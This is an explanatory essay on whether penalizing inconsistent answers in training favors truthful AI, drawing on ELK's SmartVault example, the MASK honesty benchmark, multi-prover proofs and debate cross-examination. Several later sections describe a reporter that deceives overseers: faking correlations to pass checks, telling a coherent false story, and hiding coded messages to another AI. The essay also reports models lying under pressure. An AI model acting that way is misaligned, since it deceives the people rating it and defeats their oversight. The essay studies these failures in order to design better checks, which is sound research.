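# Does pressure for consistency across many questions favor truthful AI?

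## Two ways to earn a good rating, and what consistency adds

Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on ratings. People, or a second model standing in for them, rate the model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind of answer more likely. An answer can earn a high rating because the rater can see that it is true, or because it matches what the rater already believes, whether or not it is true. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, have therefore looked for kinds of training that favor truthful answers over merely convincing ones. One candidate is to ask the model many related questions and penalize it when its answers are inconsistent with each other.

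### Training on ratings

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it in three stages. First, developers fine-tune a language model that has already learned to predict text, using good answers that people supplied. They then collect raters' choices between pairs of answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

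*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the mathematical form of the score, written r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. Developers choose r so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other. Equal scores predict an even split, and a 2-point lead predicts that raters will pick the higher-scoring answer about 88 percent of the time. Developers then train the language model to maximize the average of r over many prompts, minus a penalty for straying too far from a reference model.

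The reward r is a per-answer reward because its input is one question and one answer. Truth affects it only through the raters' choices, so where raters prefer a false answer, r learns to score that answer higher.

A capable model also makes predictions using an internal picture of how things are, called its world model. A policy is a way of choosing outputs. A truthful policy reports what the world model contains, even if the rater won't believe it. A rater-pleasing policy gives whatever answer the rater is likely to judge correct.

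### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the difference with a story about an AI that guards a diamond. The AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and mechanical devices that can stop a thief, and the owner watches the room through a camera. A predictor inside the AI takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose videos look good.

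Many of those action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the person must judge them by the video alone. The video shows a diamond on a pedestal if the plan stops the thief, but it can show the same thing if the plan swaps the diamond for a fake or interferes with the camera. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay that retells the story for lay readers, the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens.

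The predictor's calculation must include the photograph somewhere, or it could not forecast that the screen will still show a diamond after the theft. To get that information, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Their first attempt would be to train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to know what happened, and hope that it keeps answering honestly when people cannot tell.

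This training could produce two quite different reporters. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose probabilities depend on one another. The person's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The predictor's net may have no such variable. It might instead have a separate variable for every point in space, recording what is at that point.

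One possible reporter searches those points for the diamond and translates its position into the person's terms. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator, and in the photograph case it answers that the diamond is gone. The other reporter, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them, so it answers that the diamond is safe. In this setting, the direct translator is the truthful policy and the human simulator is the one that pleases raters.

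A truthful policy can still be wrong. The direct translator is truthful because it reports whatever the predictor has inferred. If a trick is good enough to produce a wrong prediction as well, the direct translator will report that the diamond is safe, and a rater who knows it isn't will mark the answer down.

On training cases that people judged correctly, the person's belief about the room matches its actual state. The direct translator and the human simulator therefore give the same answers and earn the same scores, and more data of the same kind cannot separate them. Which one training produces depends on the biases of the learning process, for instance toward whichever is simpler to represent or needs less computation.

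Mistakes by the raters break the tie in favor of the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get five wrong, while the predictor gets them all right. The human simulator can match every label, including the mistakes, while the direct translator matches 9,995. Collecting more labels with the same error rate widens this small margin.

Christiano and colleagues set this problem aside. They expect that developers can reduce labeling errors, for example by penalizing only answers that a person is confident are wrong, or by training an AI critic to point out the person's possible mistakes. They also argue that a method that favored the direct translator under perfect labels would still do so with a small number of bad ones. If 10,000 cases were enough to train the direct translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would do no harm. Setting labeling errors aside is a reasonable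 way to isolate the theoretical difficulty, but such a low error rate is a demanding standard for ordinary rating work, where raters cannot settle many of the questions.

### What counts as consistent

Rating answers one at a time also misses contradictions between them. The essay on truthful AI describes a hypothetical language model that, when asked what happens if you break a mirror, answers that you get seven years of bad luck. When asked whether breaking a mirror really brings seven years of bad luck, the same model calls it a superstition. Each answer is a likely enough continuation of its question, but they cannot both be right, and a reader who sees both can tell this without knowing anything about mirrors.

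Researchers use "consistency" for several properties of this sort. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviews work from 2019 to 2025 and finds no agreed definition. Authors often made up their own, and some of these conflict. In the plainest sense, a consistent model does not assert a claim in one answer and deny it in another.

In a wider sense, consistency means agreement with a stated rule. Under a negation rule, a model that accepts a statement must reject its opposite. Under a symmetry rule, swapping two inputs must not change the verdict, so a model asked whether two sentences mean the same thing must give the same answer whichever comes first. Under a transitivity rule, a model that accepts that the vault is in the museum and the museum is in Paris must also accept that the vault is in Paris. A consistency check compares answers to related questions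 against a rule that the true answers must obey, and the person running it does not need to know the true answers.

Rules about probability are harder to specify. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person who expects that a block will probably still be where it was a moment ago. A reporter whose answers violated that expectation over many cases would look suspicious. But people's expectations are sometimes wrong, and a strict check against them could punish a reporter for being right. Christiano and colleagues leave open how to set up such checks in general.

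The remaining sense is stability under rewording. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) is about models that answer a question correctly but get it wrong when it is reworded. Such a model may well have learned the fact and still fail to give it reliably. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) keep the question the same, put a harmless sentence in front of it, and measure how far the model's answers shift. For example, they precede a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019 with a remark that artists may release an EP in any year of their career.

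Stable answers tend to be accurate, but not always. Wu and colleagues compute their stability score without checking whether answers are correct, then test how well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over 16 models, the score achieved 0.917 on arithmetic word problems, 0.823 on short factual questions and 0.597 on high-school statistics. Stability is therefore better evidence of correctness in some subjects than in others, and in statistics it is not much better than chance. One reason a stable answer can be wrong is that a model can learn a mistake thoroughly and repeat it however the question is asked.

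In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model states, what it believes, and the facts. A model is accurate when its belief matches the facts. It lies when it states something that differs from its belief and intends the listener to accept the statement. To test for lying, they gave models a reason to state something false, such as an instruction to write a press statement for a client with something to hide, and compared the results with the same models' answers to neutral questions.

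Models from early 2025 did poorly. Among ten that Ren and colleagues list, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest. Later models may behave differently, but these results show that a model can know more without reporting its beliefs more faithfully.

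This test uses consistency to infer what a model believes, since Ren and colleagues cannot observe beliefs directly. They ask for the belief three times without pressure, add two indirect questions when the matter is yes-or-no, and record no belief if the answers disagree. They then identify a lie when the answer under pressure does not match the neutral ones. If a model told the same falsehood under pressure and in every neutral question, they would count it as honest but mistaken.

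The vault example shows how these properties combine. When the photograph is over the lens and the predictor has registered it, a reporter might answer that the diamond is gone and that the camera does not show the real room. Those answers are consistent, accurate and honest. Another reporter might answer that the diamond is safe and that the camera is working normally. Those answers are just as consistent, but both are false. A set of answers that contains false ones but breaks none of the rules being checked is called a coherent falsehood.

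### Consistency as part of the reward

For consistency to affect training, some part of the score has to depend on more than one answer. The simplest way to arrange this is to add up the per-answer rewards and subtract a charge for every broken rule:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i, y_i) \; - \; \lambda V$$

Here R is the total reward for a batch of n questions, x_i is the i-th question, y_i is the model's answer to it, and r(x_i, y_i) is the per-answer reward from before. V is the number of cross-question rules that the n answers break. The weight λ (lambda), which is zero or more, sets how much each broken rule reduces R. If λ is zero, only the per-answer rewards remain. If λ is above zero, R is a cross-question reward, because one question and its answer are not enough to compute it.

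Christiano and colleagues use the same form in their pseudocode, a loss plus lambda times a penalty. The sign differs because training lowers a loss and raises a reward. A penalty on inconsistent answers is one of several they consider. Their version replaces the count V with a graded score for how implausible a person finds the pattern of answers.

A made-up case shows what λ can do. The diamond, the only thing ever kept on the pedestal, has been stolen. Ana has seen only the camera picture and believes the diamond is still there. Ben has also read the door log and believes it is gone. Ana asks whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and Ben asks whether the pedestal is empty. An answer earns 1 if the person who asked approves of it and 0 otherwise. The only consistency rule is that the two questions must get opposite answers.

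| Answer to Ana | Answer to Ben | Per-answer rewards | Rules broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, it is there | Yes, it is empty | 1 + 1 | 1 | 2 − λ |
| No, it is gone | Yes, it is empty | 0 + 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Yes, it is there | No, it is not empty | 1 + 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without a penalty, telling each person what they believe earns the most. Once λ exceeds 1, that strategy earns less than either the truth or the false story that the diamond never left. The penalty doesn't change how the truth compares with that false story at any value of λ. If Ben had also trusted the camera, the false story would earn 2 and the truth would earn nothing.

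People who accept this arithmetic can still hold three different views about real training. The first is that consistency favors truth, because with enough questions a single world model keeps its answers compatible without extra effort, while answers tailored to each rater must constantly be reconciled. The second is that coherent falsehoods survive, because a false story that breaks none of the checked rules incurs no penalty, however large λ is. The third is that pressure for consistency is mostly absent, because raters seldom compare answers to different questions, so λ is near zero in practice.

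## The case that consistency favors truth

The argument that consistency favors truth rests mainly on the extra work of reconciling answers tailored to each rater, which a truthful policy never has to do. If training tends to find the policy that earns a high reward with the least work, enough cross-checking could lead it to a truthful one.

### Comparing answers across situations

Christiano and colleagues turn this idea into a training strategy called "penalize inconsistencies across different inputs". Developers run the same predictor on many situations and look for patterns across the reporter's answers that nobody could see in a single answer.

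Suppose two plans for the SmartVault involve almost the same actions and produce almost the same video. Both tamper with the camera, but a person can spot the tampering in only one of them. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that case, each answer looks reasonable alone, but comparing them suggests that the reporter mentions tampering only when a person would notice it.

The human simulator is vulnerable to this comparison because it produces the most convincing answer for each input separately and does nothing to make that answer consistent with its other answers.

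An appendix to the 2021 report gives an algorithm. Developers choose a quantity that people can describe in ordinary language, such as the location of the diamond, and list all its possible values. They then sample many situations, run the predictor on each, and ask the reporter which value is the best description. Counting the answers gives a distribution:

$$\hat{p}(v) = \frac{\text{number of situations in which the reporter answers } v}{N}$$

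Here v is one of the possible values and N is the number of situations. A person looks at the whole distribution and scores how implausible it would be if the reporter were a direct translator. Training adds that score to the usual loss:

$$\text{loss} = \ell(q, a) + \lambda \, I(\hat{p})$$

The first term, ℓ(q, a), is the loss for giving answer a to question q. I(p̂) is the implausibility score, and λ is the weight on inconsistency, which the pseudocode sets to 0.1. Developers could pick the quantities at random, but Christiano and colleagues think concentrating on tests the reporter is likely to fail would be more efficient.

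As with other consistency checks, the person needs a reasonable idea of what an honest set of answers would look like, but does not need to know the true answers.

### A suspicious correlation

Christiano and colleagues give one example of such a pattern. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. Across some range of action sequences, the SmartVault has a 1 percent chance of stopping the robber and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2 percent of the time.

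Some of these action sequences repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. This can corrupt neighboring locations and eventually the camera feed. The predictor has learned how this works and assigns a 49 percent chance to tampering whenever the memory pattern appears. A person can notice the pattern too, but sees nothing important in it and leaves the chance of tampering at 1 percent.

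When the memory pattern is present, the predictor predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. The human simulator explains the predicted videos as a person would. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond finds a successful defense and tampering equally likely as explanations. The human simulator therefore assigns about 25 percent to each across cases with the memory pattern. It almost never reports both together, because either one is enough to explain the video.

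The direct translator reports the predictor's probabilities. In the example, tampering and a successful defense are independent, so neither makes the other more or less likely.

| When the memory pattern is present | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of tampering | 25% | 49% |
| Chance that the diamond is safe | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of both, as reported | under 1% | about 0.5% |
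| Chance of both, if independent | about 6% | about 0.5% |

The human simulator's answers make tampering and safety seem almost mutually exclusive. That correlation comes from how a person interprets the video, not from anything in the vault. Penalizing such correlations would therefore penalize the human simulator more than the direct translator.

Developers can work out which correlation to penalize from the reporter's answers. They ask it about four yes-or-no properties: whether the memory pattern is present, whether tampering occurred, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. The frequencies of the 16 possible combinations show whether the diamond looks safe more or less often than a person would expect given the pattern. Human-style reasoning should produce a negative correlation between tampering and safety if it looks safe more often than expected, and a positive correlation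 if it looks safe less often.

Real events may not be independent. The SmartVault might have the resources to defend the diamond or tamper with the camera, but not both, and then even an honest reporter would show a negative correlation. Christiano and colleagues argue that the human simulator's negative correlation would still be larger, but acknowledge that noticing the memory pattern might take a person a lot of work. The example is good evidence that a check can separate the two reporters without knowledge of the facts, but weaker evidence that people could find enough such checks in practice.

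### Why honesty could be the cheapest way to pass

Training with these penalties might improve the human simulator instead of replacing it. To make the whole collection of answers look right, an improved version would adjust each answer to account for the other situations a person might compare. If developers choose those situations at random, the reporter has no information about which ones matter. The number of possible situations also grows exponentially with the number of details that can vary, and 30 yes-or-no details already give more than a billion. The direct translator can ignore the other situations because it only has to report what the predictor has inferred about the current one.

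This difference matters only if training favors reporters that compute less. Christiano and colleagues first consider penalizing the reporter for computing time, without any consistency checks. The human simulator has to run inference in the person's Bayes net for every question, while the direct translator can reuse the predictor's existing inferences. But a predictor's net might contain ten trillion variables, and translating even a simple fact might mean going through many of them. Imitating a person's reasoning about the training cases could then be quicker than translating. Consistency checks are supposed to restore the advantage of translation by making dishonest answers harder to compute.

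The same report also describes a reporter that might learn to look consistent with little computation. The report calls its argument for that possibility "very far from watertight" and suggests that some consistency check could still give direct translation a large advantage.

Pressure for consistency might help even if it doesn't produce an honest reporter. Suppose the highest-scoring reporter is dishonest, but translates the predictor's world model internally because that is the fastest way to keep its answers consistent. Training would then have produced a working translator as one part of a dishonest system. Christiano and colleagues think this could solve the hardest part of the problem, since developers could look for a way to separate the translator from the rest of the system. They estimate a less than 50 percent chance of improving their penalties enough for a typical bad reporter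 to contain the knowledge needed for translation.

They also suggest using consistency to make the direct translator, the honest reporter, simpler to specify. In a deliberately unrealistic example, the predictor describes the world in terms of quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. Writing out which arrangements of quarks are diamonds would take an enormous amount of information. Developers could instead state a few facts, such as that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle, and search for a definition that fits them. A few facts may be enough to pick out diamonds uniquely, whereas a human simulator has to contain everything a person believes about diamonds. Consistency would then supply most of the direct translator's definition, as well as penalizing the human simulator.

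### Isolated policies

Paul Christiano had made a more general argument earlier that year in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). He imagines a model that understands French answering questions from someone who doesn't. That person can't verify the model's description of a sentence's tone, but can reject an answer that isn't about tone. They can also compare the claimed tone with the sentence's literal meaning, or ask about the same construction in several sentences and see whether the descriptions agree.

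Each consistency check eliminates some ways of answering badly. Christiano expects a strict set of checks to leave models that are either "telling the truth or bullshitting very convincingly". Training also rewards correct answers on subjects the person can verify. It might be easiest for a model that already answers truthfully on those subjects to do the same on all others.

Jonathan Uesato, an AI researcher who commented on the post, argued that training a model to be plausible produces plausible answers, but not necessarily correct ones. He expected the checks to remove some errors and make the remaining ones harder to spot.

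Christiano replied by picturing every possible policy for answering questions as a point in a vast space. At the start, training has to find the one honest point among all the others. After strict checks have removed most of the space, perhaps only a few isolated points remain, including the honest one. Training then has to select among these very different policies, and the honest one may well be the easiest to learn. Christiano added that this picture was too optimistic if taken literally, and that many policies might still remain.

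Uesato rejected the claim that the policies that passed the checks would be isolated from one another. He thought the checks would narrow the space of policies in some directions and leave it wide open in others. On his view, a completely honest policy would pass, as would a coherent but often inaccurate one and policies at every level of accuracy in between.

Twenty yes-or-no questions have 2^20, or about a million, possible sets of answers when no rules link them. If 19 rules link the questions in a chain, so that each answer determines the next, only two sets satisfy every rule, the true one and the one that gets every question wrong. Changing one answer in either set breaks a rule, so both are isolated points in Christiano's sense.

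If the same questions are instead arranged in ten unrelated pairs, with one rule linking the two answers in each pair, then 2^10, or 1,024, sets of answers pass the checks. One set has no false answers, one has all 20 wrong, and the rest have an even number of false answers in between. A policy can therefore move from complete honesty to complete falsehood one pair at a time without failing a check, which is close to Uesato's picture.

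The two arrangements also differ in how much the rater gains from an anchor question, whose answer the rater can verify independently. One anchor in the chain eliminates the false set, leaving only the true one. One anchor among the pairs still leaves 512 sets, and the rater would need ten anchors, one in each pair, to identify the true set. Whether the remaining sets are isolated therefore depends on how closely the questions are connected, and adding more unconnected questions does not help.

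Christiano made the related point in the exchange that if an answer follows completely from several correct answers, a consistency check ensures that it is correct too. Uesato agreed with the logic but thought the condition rarely held, because the answers a person already has usually do not uniquely determine the one they want.

Christiano addressed the question of isolation by asking what a coherent but often inaccurate policy would be. He argued that a model already has to do a lot of work to look coherent, including learning what people mean by the terms in the question. He proposed adding checks until the model's answers looked coherent however a person investigated them, even with kinds of checks not used in training. He considered honesty much more plausible at that point.

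They also disagreed about the evidence. Uesato gave training for plausibility alone less than a 1 percent chance of working. He cited systems that had learned to exploit badly specified rewards, and summarization models trained with careless raters. Christiano answered that careless raters are also careless about coherence, and that nobody in those experiments had asked several questions about a text and checked whether the answers agreed. Uesato accepted that nobody had "really tried" the idea, but still counted the failures of partial attempts against it.

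Uesato said Christiano's proposal of increasingly thorough checks made more sense to him, though he remained pessimistic about it. He had more confidence in using AI to help people evaluate difficult answers directly. Christiano thought such help would eventually be inadequate for some questions, and that thorough coherence checks might get honest answers to them. Neither had results that could settle the disagreement, and both wanted to see the experiments.

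### Two provers who cannot communicate

A better-established version of the argument that lying consistently is harder than telling the truth comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier chooses some questions at random and tries to accept true claims while rejecting false ones with high probability.

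With one prover, the verifier can check exactly the claims in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Christiano and colleagues explain that the verifier can't check more than this because a computer with that much memory can work out the most convincing thing a prover could say. It can then determine whether the best possible prover would succeed, which settles the claim without a prover.

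With two provers, the verifier can check claims in the class NEXP. A solution to a NEXP problem can be exponentially long, and checking it can take exponential time. Theorists expect NEXP to be larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it. The two provers can agree on a plan beforehand, but they cannot communicate once the questions begin. Neither knows what the verifier has asked the other, so to get a false claim accepted they need a story that works for every combination of questions. *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers* (2012) constructs a proof system of this kind, but with three provers, for a problem at least as hard as any other in NEXP.

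Graph coloring shows how the separation works. The graph K4 has four points, A, B, C and D, with an edge between every pair, making six edges. In a valid coloring, the two ends of every edge have different colors. Three colors are not enough for K4, because two of the four points would have to share a color, and an edge connects them. The provers nevertheless claim to have a valid coloring with red, green and blue.

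Suppose the verifier questions a single prover, one edge at a time, and judges each answer alone. The prover can answer "red and green" every time, whether the edge is between A and B or between A and D. Every answer follows the rule, even though no coloring of the whole graph could produce all of them. A reward that scores each answer alone has the same weakness.

*Graph Theory and its Uses in Graph Algorithms and Beyond* (2023) describes a protocol that uses two provers instead. The verifier picks a random edge and asks the first prover for the colors of both ends. It then picks one of those ends at random and asks the second prover for its color. The claim passes the round only if the first prover's two colors differ and both provers give the same color for the end they were both asked about.

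The second prover sees only one point, so a fixed plan for answering amounts to a coloring of all four points. If the plan colors A red, B green, C blue and D red, the edge between A and D has red at both ends. If the verifier picks that edge, the first prover has to give A and D different colors, so it must disagree with the second prover about at least one of them.

The verifier picks the bad edge with probability 1/6, and then picks an end where the provers disagree with probability at least 1/2:

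$$P(\text{caught in one round}) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{12}$$

Choosing answers at random does not help the provers, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed plans and each of those has at least one bad edge. If the verifier plays 50 rounds one after another, the provers' chance of surviving them all is at most

$$\left(\frac{11}{12}\right)^{50} \approx 0.013$$

or about 1.3 percent.

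A single reporter can serve as both provers if developers run it separately on two questions. Both runs use the same trained network, so they share a plan, but neither has access to the other's question. Christiano and colleagues create this situation by comparing a reporter's answers on randomly chosen inputs.

The verifier can also hide which answers it will compare. *Quantum Proofs* (2016) describes a protocol in which the second prover receives two questions, one that overlaps with the first prover's and one chosen at random. The second prover doesn't know which is which, so it is harder for it to coordinate with the first.

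All of this depends on keeping the provers apart. If one prover sees both the edge and the point in a round, it can repeat the color it has already given. Similarly, a language model that receives two related questions in the same conversation can make its second answer match its first.

In theory, even cutting off all messages is not always enough. The coloring check can fail when the provers share entangled quantum particles, whose measurements can match more closely than any prearranged plan allows. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* identifies a graph of 32,768 points on which such provers can pass every time, although no valid coloring exists. Copies of a language model don't share such particles, so developers should more realistically be concerned about information passing between runs through stored memory or a shared conversation record.

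### Cross-examination in debate

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano applied this kind of separation to AI debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a human judge decides which was more convincing. The hope is that a false claim will be hard to defend when an equally capable opponent can attack it.

A debater can defend a false claim by leaving it vague. Suppose a debater says that a vault's door log "shows nothing unusual". If the opponent points to an entry at 2 a.m., the debater can say that "unusual" meant a forced lock. If the opponent points to a forced lock instead, the debater can say that "unusual" meant an entry outside working hours. Either explanation sounds acceptable, and the judge hears only one of them.

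Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the debate. That copy has made the claim about the door log but has not seen the objection. When the opponent asks what would count as unusual, the copy has to answer without knowing which definition will be useful later. If its answer conflicts with the debater's later explanation, the judge can see the conflict.

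The copies all argue for the same side but cannot see one another's questions, like the two provers in the coloring protocol. Ordinary debate between two opponents lets a judge with limited computing time settle problems in the complexity class PSPACE, and cross-examination extends this to NEXP. Christiano and colleagues remark that two cooperating provers who cannot communicate are much more powerful than two competing ones.

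Both results assume that the debaters play optimally. Training may not produce such debaters, so the results do not show that real models would become honest under cross-examination, but they show that the judge gains a great deal from being able to question separated copies, which only requires running the model again.

### Where the analogy is weak

K4 is a convenient example because a random question has a good chance of reaching the bad edge. In a graph with a million edges and only one bad edge, the provers could limit their chance of being caught to one in two million per round, and 50 rounds would almost certainly miss the error. In proof systems for NEXP, the verifier avoids this problem by asking about an algebraic encoding of the whole solution, in which an error in one place affects the answers in many other places. The verifier also tests that the provers are using a proper encoding.

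Questions about the world do not have that form. A false answer about the diamond may conflict with the door log, the alarm and the weight on the pedestal, but many false answers conflict with few of the answers to questions anyone would think to ask. Random cross-checking could take a very long time to find a contradiction in those cases. Choosing questions that are likely to expose the reporter would help, if developers know which questions those are.

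The verifier in the coloring protocol wants to know whether any valid coloring exists, and a lie about K4 fails because K4 has none. Someone who asks about the diamond already knows that at least one consistent account exists, because the real events provide one, and wants to know which consistent account is true.

Removing the edge between A and D from K4 produces the same difficulty. Three colors are now enough if A and D share one, and there are six valid colorings. Suppose someone has painted the points in one of these six ways and the verifier wants to find out which. The two provers can agree on any of the six before the questions begin and pass every round, no matter how many there are. If the verifier can look at one point directly, two colorings remain possible, and looking at a second point of a different color leaves only the real one.

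## The case that a coherent falsehood passes the same checks

A reporter that answers questions about the vault may be able to give consistent but false answers, just as provers can agree on a valid but incorrect coloring. If even one false account of events satisfies every rule that developers check, something other than the penalty must determine whether training produces that account or the truth.

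### The "look consistent game"

Christiano and colleagues raise this objection against their own proposal to penalize inconsistencies across inputs. Under that penalty, a dishonest reporter can't just imitate a person's answer to each question separately. It has to give answers that pass whatever checks a person can apply, which they call playing the "look consistent game." The proposal may fail if a dishonest reporter can do this with less computation than honest translation takes.

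Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists. Otherwise, consistency checks alone would determine the truth, and people rarely settle factual questions that way. Suppose the vault's door log has no entries for Tuesday night. Perhaps nobody came in, or perhaps a thief came in and erased the entry. Both stories fit the log, but a person prefers the first because it is simpler and the log has been reliable before. Christiano and colleagues think such preferences are extremely important for choosing between consistent stories, and a consistency rule does not supply them. Developers could let the person mark down complicated stories as well, but then an honest report of an elaborate theft would lose points.

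Cheating also has to take little computation. A cheating reporter only needs to look consistent to a person, so the difficulty of cheating depends mostly on the person's model of the world, while the difficulty of honest translation depends on the predictor's model, which may be vastly larger. For a large enough predictor, cheating could take less computation than translating, and training that favors policies that use less computation would then favor the dishonest one. That would reverse the argument that honesty is the least computationally demanding way to pass, which Christiano and colleagues call far from watertight.

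### Faking a correlation

An appendix to the 2021 report describes how a reporter might cheat on one check. In the memory-pattern example, the human simulator's answers make tampering and a successful defense look almost mutually exclusive, and the check penalizes that negative correlation. A dishonest reporter can start from the human simulator's probabilities and look for a property of the situation, here the memory pattern, that would lead human-style reasoning to link two other properties too strongly. It then shifts its answers to offset that link, without changing what they imply about the video. It repeats this with other properties until the reduction in the penalty outweighs the loss from departing from the answers a person would give.

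The human simulator gives each event a 25 percent chance and both together under 1 percent. A reporter could instead answer as if each had about a 29 percent chance and both together about 9 percent. The two events would then be independent, so a check for correlation would find none. The diamond would still look safe about half the time, even though the predictor gives it only a 1 percent chance of being safe.

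To shift its answers in the right direction, the reporter has to determine whether a person over- or underestimates how often the diamond looks safe when the memory pattern is present. It could run the predictor on many situations, but that would take a lot of compute. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it could use an intermediate model instead. If the person's Bayes net has size N, the intermediate model might have size 2N and the predictor's net 10^12 × N. Assuming that compute grows in proportion to size, a million runs of the intermediate model would take about 1/500,000 as much compute as one pass through the predictor's net.

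Such a small model might not be good enough. A model only twice the size of the person's might correct just a small fraction of their mistakes. But the reporter only has to hide the correlations that a person would find suspicious, and the largest of those come from the person's largest mistakes, such as estimating 1 percent when the answer is 49 percent. A slightly better model could plausibly catch many of these large mistakes. It would do worse on tampering that only the predictor can model, so the check might still work there. Christiano and colleagues call their account a rough sketch, and say that rejecting a particular check would require writing out both the check and the cheat and verifying that the cheat gets a low loss.

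The dishonest reporter may also look more consistent than an honest one. People make systematic errors, so true answers will sometimes look strange to them, while a dishonest reporter can arrange its answers to look exactly right. If the SmartVault can defend the diamond or tamper with the camera but not do both, an honest reporter is penalized for the negative correlation, and a dishonest one can avoid the penalty. A larger λ would then increase the dishonest reporter's advantage. Christiano and colleagues write that they have "very little idea" whether this is fatal to approaches based on consistency.

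### Facts that no check reaches

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for ways to get an AI to report what it knows, and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describe a popular family of proposals in which developers reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI, which might, for instance, have to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. The hope was that true answers would be the most useful.

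A reporter can defeat this by putting a code in its answers to the many questions that people cannot settle. It can answer those however it likes, so the pattern of answers can carry a message to the second AI. Some entrants therefore added consistency rules, which stop the reporter from making up each of these answers independently.

The reporter could respond by considering all the worlds that a person would think possible after seeing the video, picking one, and answering every question as if that world were real. Its answers would agree with one another even if that world were false, because they would all describe the same world, and the choice of world would convey the message. The Alignment Research Center was not sure that a reporter could do this with a manageable amount of computation. It considered this a substantial extra assumption, and awarded prizes to proposals that failed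 only if the assumption was true.

Some false answers are easy to keep consistent because they concern facts unconnected to anything else. One example in the contest results is what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A reporter can say anything about that without contradicting its answers about the vault. Developers can avoid this problem by leaving out irrelevant questions, but they cannot leave out the question of tampering. When a person watching the video cannot tell whether anyone tampered with the camera, the video is compatible with either answer, and with many stories about who did it and how. The checks may therefore fail to settle the fact the owner most needs to know.

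### A stock count

A small example shows when a consistency penalty separates the truth from a coherent falsehood. A shop trains a model to answer four questions about its stock, and the shop's manager rates the answers. The shop opened the month with 100 units, took delivery of 40, sold 60 and closed with 80. An answer earns 1 point if it is the number the manager expects, and the model loses λ if its answers break this rule:

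$$\text{closing} = \text{opening} + \text{deliveries} - \text{sales}$$

In case (a), the manager wrongly believes that the shop sold 50 units and is right about everything else.

| Opening, deliveries, sales, closing | Answers the manager expects | Rules broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 40, 50, 80 (the manager's beliefs) | 4 | 1 | 4 − λ |
| 100, 40, 60, 80 (the truth) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 100, 40, 50, 90 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
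| 90, 40, 50, 80 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 100, 30, 50, 80 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Once λ exceeds 1, giving the manager every number she expects is no longer the best policy. But changing any one of the four numbers satisfies the rule, and only one of those changes corrects the mistake. The truth therefore ties with three coherent falsehoods. A larger λ does not break the tie, and a rule that linked more numbers would allow more false corrections.

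In case (b), the manager expects 100, 40, 50 and 90. These numbers satisfy the rule, so a model that gives her all of them earns 4 with no penalty. The truth earns 2, because she is wrong about both sales and closing stock, so the false answers score higher at every value of λ. She could reach these numbers by starting with one mistaken belief about sales and correctly calculating the closing stock from it. A rater who reasons well from a false belief is therefore harder to correct with a consistency penalty than one whose beliefs conflict.

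Case (c) adds an anchor question to case (a) by also asking the model to report the shop's receipts. The bank statement shows that the shop took in 600, and every unit sells for 10. The model earns 1 point for answering 600 and loses another λ if the receipts it reports are not 10 times the sales it reports.

| Answers | Points | Rules broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's beliefs, with receipts of 600 | 5 | 2 | 5 − 2λ |
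| The manager's beliefs, with receipts of 500 | 4 | 1 | 4 − λ |
| The truth, with receipts of 600 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Any of the three coherent falsehoods, with receipts of 600 | 4 | 1 | 4 − λ |
| Any of the three coherent falsehoods, with receipts of 500 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three coherent falsehoods put sales at 50, so each either contradicts the bank statement or breaks the price rule. When λ exceeds 1/2, no other answer is as good as the truth.

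The same anchor is not enough in case (b). The truth now earns 3 points, for the opening stock, the deliveries and the receipts. The manager's four numbers earn 4 if the model also reports receipts of 500, which breaks neither rule. If developers made the anchor worth 3 points and set λ above 2, the truth would outscore the manager's version. It would still tie with two other false sets of answers, which have the right sales but use an opening stock of 110 or deliveries of 50 to reach a closing stock of 90. Counting the units on the shelves would break the tie by showing the manager that the closing stock is 80, which turns case (b) into case (c).

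### Coherence and truth in philosophy

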